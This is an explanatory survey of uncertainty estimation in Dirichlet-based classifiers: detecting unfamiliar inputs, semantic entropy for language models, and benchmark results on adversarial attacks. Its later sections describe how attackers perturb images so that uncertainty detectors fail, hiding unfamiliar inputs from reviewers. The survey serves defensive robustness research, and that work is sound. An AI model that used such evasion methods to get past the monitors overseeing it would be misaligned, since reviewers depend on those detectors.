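Hofman and colleagues tested each classifier on familiar images by discarding its most uncertain predictions and averaging the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. The average accuracy on ImageNet was 92.7 per cent for the ordinary network, 93.5 for the ensemble, 90.7 for the evidential network and 87.9 for the Posterior Network. They ranked the evidential network's predictions by the entropy of its class probabilities, not by vacuity, so its result reflects those probabilities more than its total concentration.

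The loss of accuracy was much larger when labels were scarce. In another experiment, each method started with 1,000 labelled examples and repeatedly chose 1,000 more. On a table of measurements of handwritten letters, the evidential network's accuracy averaged 17.7 per cent over these rounds, while an ordinary network given randomly chosen examples averaged 93.4 per cent. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 62.2 and 79.4 per cent. The evidential network barely learned the letters task, so that experiment shows little about whether its uncertainty estimates help in choosing useful examples.

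A small accuracy loss can be worth accepting if the detector prevents more serious errors. Neither benchmark shows such a benefit for the original evidential method, because detectors that needed no more computation were generally at least as good.

### Uncertainty where data are known to be absent

Image benchmarks have to take their unfamiliar inputs from another dataset, and nobody knows how much relevant training data lies near each image. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, avoided this problem by using three artificial two-class datasets whose generating functions they knew. This let them check whether uncertainty rises as a point moves away from the bulk of the data.

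Researchers compared an evidential network with an ensemble, an ensemble trained to encourage disagreement, Monte Carlo dropout, and two statistical methods that do not use neural networks. They measured uncertainty by the standard deviation of the first class's probability. For a Dirichlet, this depends on both the mean and α0, so a network that strongly favors one class far from the training data can look more certain by this score than by vacuity.

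All six methods gave reasonably well-calibrated class probabilities, but none of the four neural methods gave uncertainties that consistently reflected the lack of data far from the training points. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising beyond their three datasets. Their result is compatible with an AUROC of 89 per cent on photographs, because a score can rank most images from a particular dataset correctly and still fall with distance from the training data in some directions.

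Good calibration on a test set does not protect against overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose there are two classes, and the only label observed near some input belongs to the first. An estimate that matches the observed frequency gives that class a probability of 1, whereas an estimate with a flat prior gives it 2/3. With thousands of labels nearby, the two estimates almost coincide. Most inputs in a calibration test are familiar, so the test can hardly distinguish a cautious method from one that is overconfident where data are scarce.

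### Language models

A language model chooses each next token (a word or part of a word) from a fixed vocabulary, so the sum of its exponentiated raw scores could serve as an α0 for each token. But if the model is trained with cross-entropy, the loss does not determine this sum, just as it does not for an image classifier. Uncertainty about the next token is also a poor substitute for uncertainty about the answer, because different wordings can express the same answer.

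The software of Hofman and colleagues uses another method, called semantic entropy. The language model answers the same question several times, and a second model groups the answers by meaning. The score is the entropy of the group sizes. If 15 of 20 answers share one meaning and the other five share another, the score is 0.56. If all 20 share one meaning, the score is zero, even if the wording differs.

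Semantic entropy measures total uncertainty, so an ambiguous question can raise it as much as missing knowledge can. The software includes another technique, input clarification, to separate the two causes. Semantic entropy also requires generating several answers, whereas Dirichlet networks are attractive because they need only a single forward pass. With Google's Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model, generating 20 answers took about 66 seconds one at a time and 10 seconds in a batch. The experiment measured only speed, not how well the score identifies questions that the model cannot answer.

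## How the scores fare on deliberately altered inputs

The detection tests so far used inputs that nobody had chosen to fool the network. An attacker can search for small changes to an input that do the most damage, guided by how the network's output responds to each pixel. The changes can be too slight for a person to notice. Such adversarial attacks have two different aims:

- A label attack tries to change the predicted class.
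- An uncertainty attack tries to change the score, so that a familiar input looks unfamiliar or an unfamiliar one looks familiar.

Reviewers get more flagged cases than they can handle if familiar inputs are altered to look unfamiliar, and they never see unfamiliar inputs that are altered to look familiar.

A label attack can make the prediction wrong without changing any of the scores. For example, it could move the output from the Dirichlet (98, 1, 1) to (1, 98, 1). Both have the same α0, h and mutual information, because none of the three formulas depends on which class has the evidence. A detector based on these scores can catch the attack only if the change to the image also alters α0 or how evenly it is divided among the classes.

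### The early claim for Prior Networks

Natural images make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels, so Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, reasoned that an artificial change will probably take an image out of that part. A network trained to be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs might then be uncertain about the altered image. The attacker would have to change the predicted class while keeping the uncertainty low, which should be harder than changing the class alone.

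The comparison covered four CIFAR-10 classifiers: an ordinary network, the same network with dropout, a Prior Network with CIFAR-100 as its auxiliary set, and a second Prior Network whose auxiliary set also included attacked images. Both Prior Networks were scored by mutual information, so the results do not directly concern α0 or h.

The joint success rate counts an attack only if it changes the prediction and evades the detector. The detector's threshold is the point where this rate equals the share of unaltered images that the detector rejects by mistake. The attacker knew the network's weights but ignored the detector, and improved each attack over ten steps. The joint success rate exceeded 90 per cent against the ordinary network and dropout. It peaked at 80 per cent against the plain Prior Network and at 15 per cent against the one trained on attacked images.

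Malinin and Gales set the threshold so that a joint success rate of 15 per cent also means that the detector rejects 15 per cent of unaltered images. At a rate of 80 per cent, it rejects most unaltered images and accepts most attacks, so the plain Prior Network was more certain about attacked images than about unaltered ones. Malinin and Gales noticed this reversal and suggested flagging unusually low uncertainty as well as unusually high uncertainty.

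The attacker then aimed for an output with two classes' parameters swapped, as in the example above. Almost every attack on the ordinary network produced the intended class. After many more steps, the rate was 45 per cent for the plain Prior Network and 40 per cent for the other, and the AUROC of their detectors fell by only about 10 points. Attacks designed to evade detection on one network did not evade it on another, whatever the type of model.

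Malinin and Gales concluded that with appropriate measures of uncertainty, adversarial attacks "are not a great security concern", though they also asked for tests with stronger attacks. In 2019 they extended the claim to reverse-trained networks in a paper subtitled "Improved Uncertainty and Adversarial Robustness". In the 2018 work, the second Prior Network resisted ten-step attacks despite having seen only one-step attacks in training, which is encouraging. But the 2018 evidence comes from a single dataset, and the strong result depends on having attacked images in the auxiliary set.

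### Four models under label attacks

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues later ran a broader test in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, attacking a Posterior Network, a Prior Network, an evidential network and a Dirichlet network distilled from an ensemble of five. The figures here come from the first version, of October 2020. Both that version and the one published in 2021 report that, under attack, the scores do not reliably separate right from wrong predictions, detect attacked images, or distinguish familiar from unfamiliar data.

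The radius of an attack limits how far it may move an input. The radii go up to 4 although pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so they are presumably Euclidean distances over the whole image. If so, a radius of 1.0 allows a typical change of 0.018 in each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values, or about 5 of the 256 brightness levels.

The next table shows how well α0 separates correct from wrong CIFAR-10 predictions under label attacks. AUPR is in per cent, with correct predictions as the positive class. Guessing would give an AUPR equal to the accuracy.

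| Radius | Posterior Network, accuracy | Posterior Network, AUPR | Distilled network, accuracy | Distilled network, AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.5 | 98.7 | 86.1 | 97.6 |
| 0.1 | 73.5 | 88.6 | 73.9 | 91.8 |
| 0.2 | 51.7 | 56.2 | 59.1 | 78.3 |
| 0.5 | 13.2 | 7.8 | 20.5 | 18.1 |
| 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Most of the drop from 98.7 to 1.2 reflects the collapse in accuracy, since guessing would score only 2.2 at a radius of 1.0. The score itself fails at smaller radii. For the Posterior Network, it is clearly useful at 0.1, hardly better than guessing at 0.2, and worse than guessing at 0.5, where the few correct predictions tend to have lower totals than the wrong ones.

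The first version gives the same CIFAR-10 figures for h. This is probably a mistake, because another of its tables gives h an AUPR of 98.5 on the unaltered images. On MNIST, where the two scores have separate figures, h did no better. At a radius of 1.0, the Posterior Network's AUPR was 89.5 per cent and its accuracy was 89.6 per cent.

### Detecting that an attack took place

Kopetzki and colleagues also mixed attacked and unaltered images and tested whether the scores could separate them. The lowest AUPRs in these tests are about 30.7 per cent, which is 1 − ln 2, the worst possible result for two groups of equal size. This suggests that the groups were equal, so guessing should score 50 per cent. The table gives AUPR on CIFAR-10.

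| Model | α0, radius 0.2 | α0, radius 1.0 | α0, radius 4.0 | Mutual information, radius 0.2 | Mutual information, radius 1.0 | Mutual information, radius 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior Network | 66.9 | 32.9 | 31.2 | 52.1 | 65.9 | 80.7 |
| Prior Network | 56.0 | 49.2 | 35.4 | 56.9 | 49.7 | 35.5 |
| Distilled network | 60.5 | 38.7 | 31.4 | 60.8 | 38.2 | 31.3 |
| Evidential network | 46.9 | 46.3 | 42.5 | 47.3 | 46.0 | 42.2 |

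Strongly attacked images looked more familiar than unaltered ones in all four models when measured by α0. The plain Prior Network of 2018 showed the same reversal.

For the two models that add 1 to their evidence, the loss is a likely explanation. Suppose the attacker raises the cross-entropy, log α0 − log α_y, where y is the correct class. Once the evidence for the correct class is gone, α_y is 1 and cannot fall further, so the loss can rise only if α0 rises. Changing the Dirichlet parameters from (1, 20, 1) to (1, 200, 1), for example, increases the loss from 3.1 to 5.3. An attacker who targets only the label can therefore raise α0 unintentionally.

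The Posterior Network's mutual information seems to be an exception, but the figures are hard to trust. With ten classes and every parameter at least 1, the product of mutual information and α0 lies between about 3.7 and 4.5. The two scores must therefore rank images almost identically, which is incompatible with AUPRs of 80.7 and 31.2 on the same images. Rounding may be the cause, because mutual information is a small difference between much larger numbers, and when α0 is in the millions, that difference is close to the limit of single-precision arithmetic.

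Some models can detect these attacks on MNIST, although Kopetzki and colleagues conclude that none can, whichever score is used. At a radius of 2.0, the attack cut the Prior Network's accuracy from 99.3 to 75.3 per cent, but h still detected attacked digits with an AUPR of 92.1. For the distilled network, the AUPR was 96.0 and accuracy fell to 48.8 per cent. One-step attacks were also easier to detect on CIFAR-10, where h scored between 57 and 77 per cent for all four models at every radius. The early claim for Prior Networks therefore holds for simple images and weak attacks, but fails for stronger attacks on photographs, at least when the training data includes no attacked images.

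### Attacks on the score itself

The uncertainty attacks targeted the score that the detector used. The next table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN, where guessing would give 50. Each attack altered only one of the two datasets, with a radius of 1.0. The paper calls the third score "distributional uncertainty", which is presumably mutual information.

| Model | Score | No attack | Familiar images altered | Unfamiliar images altered |
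|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior Network | α0 | 87.4 | 19.0 | 25.8 |
| Posterior Network | h | 87.0 | 20.2 | 30.3 |
| Posterior Network | Mutual information | 82.9 | 47.7 | 9.5 |
| Prior Network | α0 | 45.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Prior Network | h | 62.4 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| Prior Network | Mutual information | 48.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Distilled network | α0 | 84.9 | 9.3 | 10.4 |
| Distilled network | h | 87.0 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
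| Distilled network | Mutual information | 85.9 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| Evidential network | α0 | 61.2 | 30.5 | 14.2 |
| Evidential network | h | 88.0 | 15.5 | 42.1 |
| Evidential network | Mutual information | 63.3 | 32.1 | 15.0 |

Every result on attacked inputs is below 50, so the detectors did worse than guessing at this radius. Much smaller changes also did serious harm. At a radius of 0.2, altering the familiar images reduced the AUROC of the Posterior Network's h from 87.0 to 56.3.

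The paper's main table reports the same attacks in AUPR. The AUPR for the Posterior Network's h fell from 81.8 to 17.6 per cent when the familiar images were altered, while guessing would score about 28 per cent. According to the text, SVHN is the positive class, but the lowest values, 15.4 per cent, match the score when the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images are positives, SVHN's 26,032 test images are negatives, and every negative is ranked above every positive.

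No score is consistently the safest. For the evidential network, h did better than α0 when the unfamiliar images were altered and worse when the familiar ones were. For the distilled network, α0 did slightly better in both cases. Since all these values are below 50, the differences have little practical importance.

The differences between the two scores before any attack matter more. In the evidential network, h detected SVHN with an AUROC of 88.0 per cent, compared with 61.2 for α0. The gap was wider on MNIST against KMNIST, where h reached 81.2 and α0 only 35.9. The likely reason is again that the Dirichlet mean is more even for unfamiliar images, which raises h but not α0. In the Posterior Network on MNIST, α0 did better, with 98.4 compared with 91.6 for h.

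The Prior Network in this study was a poor detector even before the attacks. Its AUROC against SVHN was 62.4 per cent with h, whereas Malinin and Gales had reported 98.5 per cent with mutual information, also using VGG16 and CIFAR-100 as the auxiliary set. Its results under attack are therefore weak evidence of how a well-trained Prior Network would perform.

A good result under attack can also be misleading. On Sensorless Drive, the Posterior Network's h separated altered unfamiliar data from familiar data with an AUROC of 27.3 per cent at a radius of 0.5 but 99.5 per cent at 4.0. Kopetzki and colleagues suggest that the density model helps with large changes. But a radius of 4.0 permits every change that a radius of 0.5 does, so a competent attacker could do at least as much damage at 4.0. The higher AUROC there shows that the search for a harmful change failed, not that no such change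 exists.

### Stability that can be proved

Randomised smoothing avoids relying on any particular attack. It adds random noise to an input many times and lets the detector vote on each noisy copy, "familiar" or "unfamiliar". If a share p of the votes agree, then no change smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can reverse the majority. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to the matching point on the standard normal curve. With σ = 0.1, a 90 per cent majority guarantees the verdict up to a distance of 0.13, and a 99 per cent majority up to 0.23. The guarantee covers the vote, which may be wrong.

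Voting requires a yes-or-no answer, so Kopetzki and colleagues set the threshold on h for each model at the value that classified the most validation inputs correctly. They then measured the share of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images for which the answer was both correct and certifiably stable. Each cell of the table gives this share in per cent, first for familiar and then for unfamiliar images, with noise of 0.1. The columns show what the networks were trained on besides their normal data.

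| Model | Nothing added | Label attacks | Attacks on h | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Network | 83.2 / 3.7 | 99.8 / 0.0 | 1.1 / 99.2 | 1.5 / 97.5 |
| Posterior Network | 23.6 / 99.3 | 22.2 / 99.4 | 30.3 / 94.9 | 63.3 / 93.4 |
| Distilled network | 63.7 / 27.9 | 49.0 / 45.4 | 37.1 / 81.5 | 68.6 / 86.3 |
| Evidential network | 53.2 / 54.9 | 29.4 / 96.6 | 38.6 / 77.9 | 58.9 / 92.9 |

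A detector that labels everything familiar is perfectly stable and scores 100 / 0, so for a detector to be useful, its two scores should add up to well above 100. With nothing added in training, the sums are 87 for the Prior Network, 123 for the Posterior Network, 92 for the distilled network and 108 for the evidential network. The Prior Network labeled nearly all noisy images familiar, while the Posterior Network labeled most of them unfamiliar.

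As a result, the Posterior Network gave 74.9 per cent of images a verdict that was wrong and certifiably stable. The paper does not separate these errors by dataset, but together with the 23.6 per cent of correct verdicts they account for nearly all the CIFAR-10 images. When a CIFAR-10 image has such an error, the certificate guarantees that the false alarm will persist if the image is altered within the certified range.

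The trade-off did not appear on MNIST against KMNIST with the same noise and nothing added in training. The Prior Network scored 97.0 / 98.7 and the Posterior Network 93.2 / 98.4. When the noise rose to 0.5, the trade-off returned, with the Prior Network at 3.0 / 100.0 and the Posterior Network at 0.8 / 100.0.

### Why robust training shifted the balance

The size of the noise suggests why greater stability on one side comes with less stability on the other. Noise of 0.1 per pixel value moves a CIFAR-10 image by a total distance of about 5.5, while the certified radius is at most 0.38. Even noisy copies of a familiar image are unlike the clean photographs the network was trained on. If noise shifts h in the same direction for all images, familiar and unfamiliar, most of them end up on that side of a threshold chosen for clean images.

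Training on attacked images can change the direction of this shift without separating the two groups. The clearest case is the Prior Network, whose results went from 83.2 / 3.7 to 99.8 / 0.0 after training on label attacks and to 1.1 / 99.2 after training on attacks on h. Both pairs sum to about 100, and which number is high depends on the attack used in training. Training on label attacks shows the network which class an altered familiar image belongs to, but gives it no example of an altered house number that should still look unfamiliar.

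Robust training helped class predictions more. In the distilled network, training with label attacks raised the share of CIFAR-10 images with a correct and certifiably stable class from 31.7 to 41.7 per cent, and training with attacks on h raised it to 49.2 per cent. The evidential network's share stayed at 34.3 per cent with label attacks and fell to 21.9 per cent with attacks on h.

Adding random noise in training worked better for detection, raising the sums to about 157 for the Posterior Network, 155 for the distilled network and 152 for the evidential network. The paper's summary, that robust training helps on either familiar or unfamiliar images, is too pessimistic here, because the distilled and evidential networks improved on both. This makes sense if the problem is unfamiliar noise, since these networks were trained to treat a noisy photograph of a cat as a familiar input. But the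 Prior Network again improved on one kind of image and got worse on the other, and the certificate covers only small changes around images that had not been attacked.

In the 2021 version of *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki and colleagues describe the effect of adversarial training as minor and propose median smoothing, which they report "significantly increases robustness". The general technique replaces an input's score with the median score of its noisy copies. If the input moves by a distance d, the new median stays between the Φ(−d/σ) and Φ(d/σ) percentiles of the scores of the original noisy copies, where σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With d and σ both 0.1, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. The technique needs no threshold, so the smoothed scores can still rank inputs.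 The guarantee is useful for detection only if the resulting ranges for familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap much. Smoothing also needs many forward passes per input, which removes the speed advantage of a Dirichlet output.

Attacks on uncertainty have since become a separate research topic, and *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) reviews existing work. Charpentier (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Independent and Non-Independent Data*, lists behaviour under adversarial changes as a requirement for any uncertainty estimate. The four models that he and Kopetzki tested date from 2020 or earlier, so their results do not cover the evidential losses proposed since 2023. Some of those losses rank unaltered images better, but their ranking may still get worse under attack.
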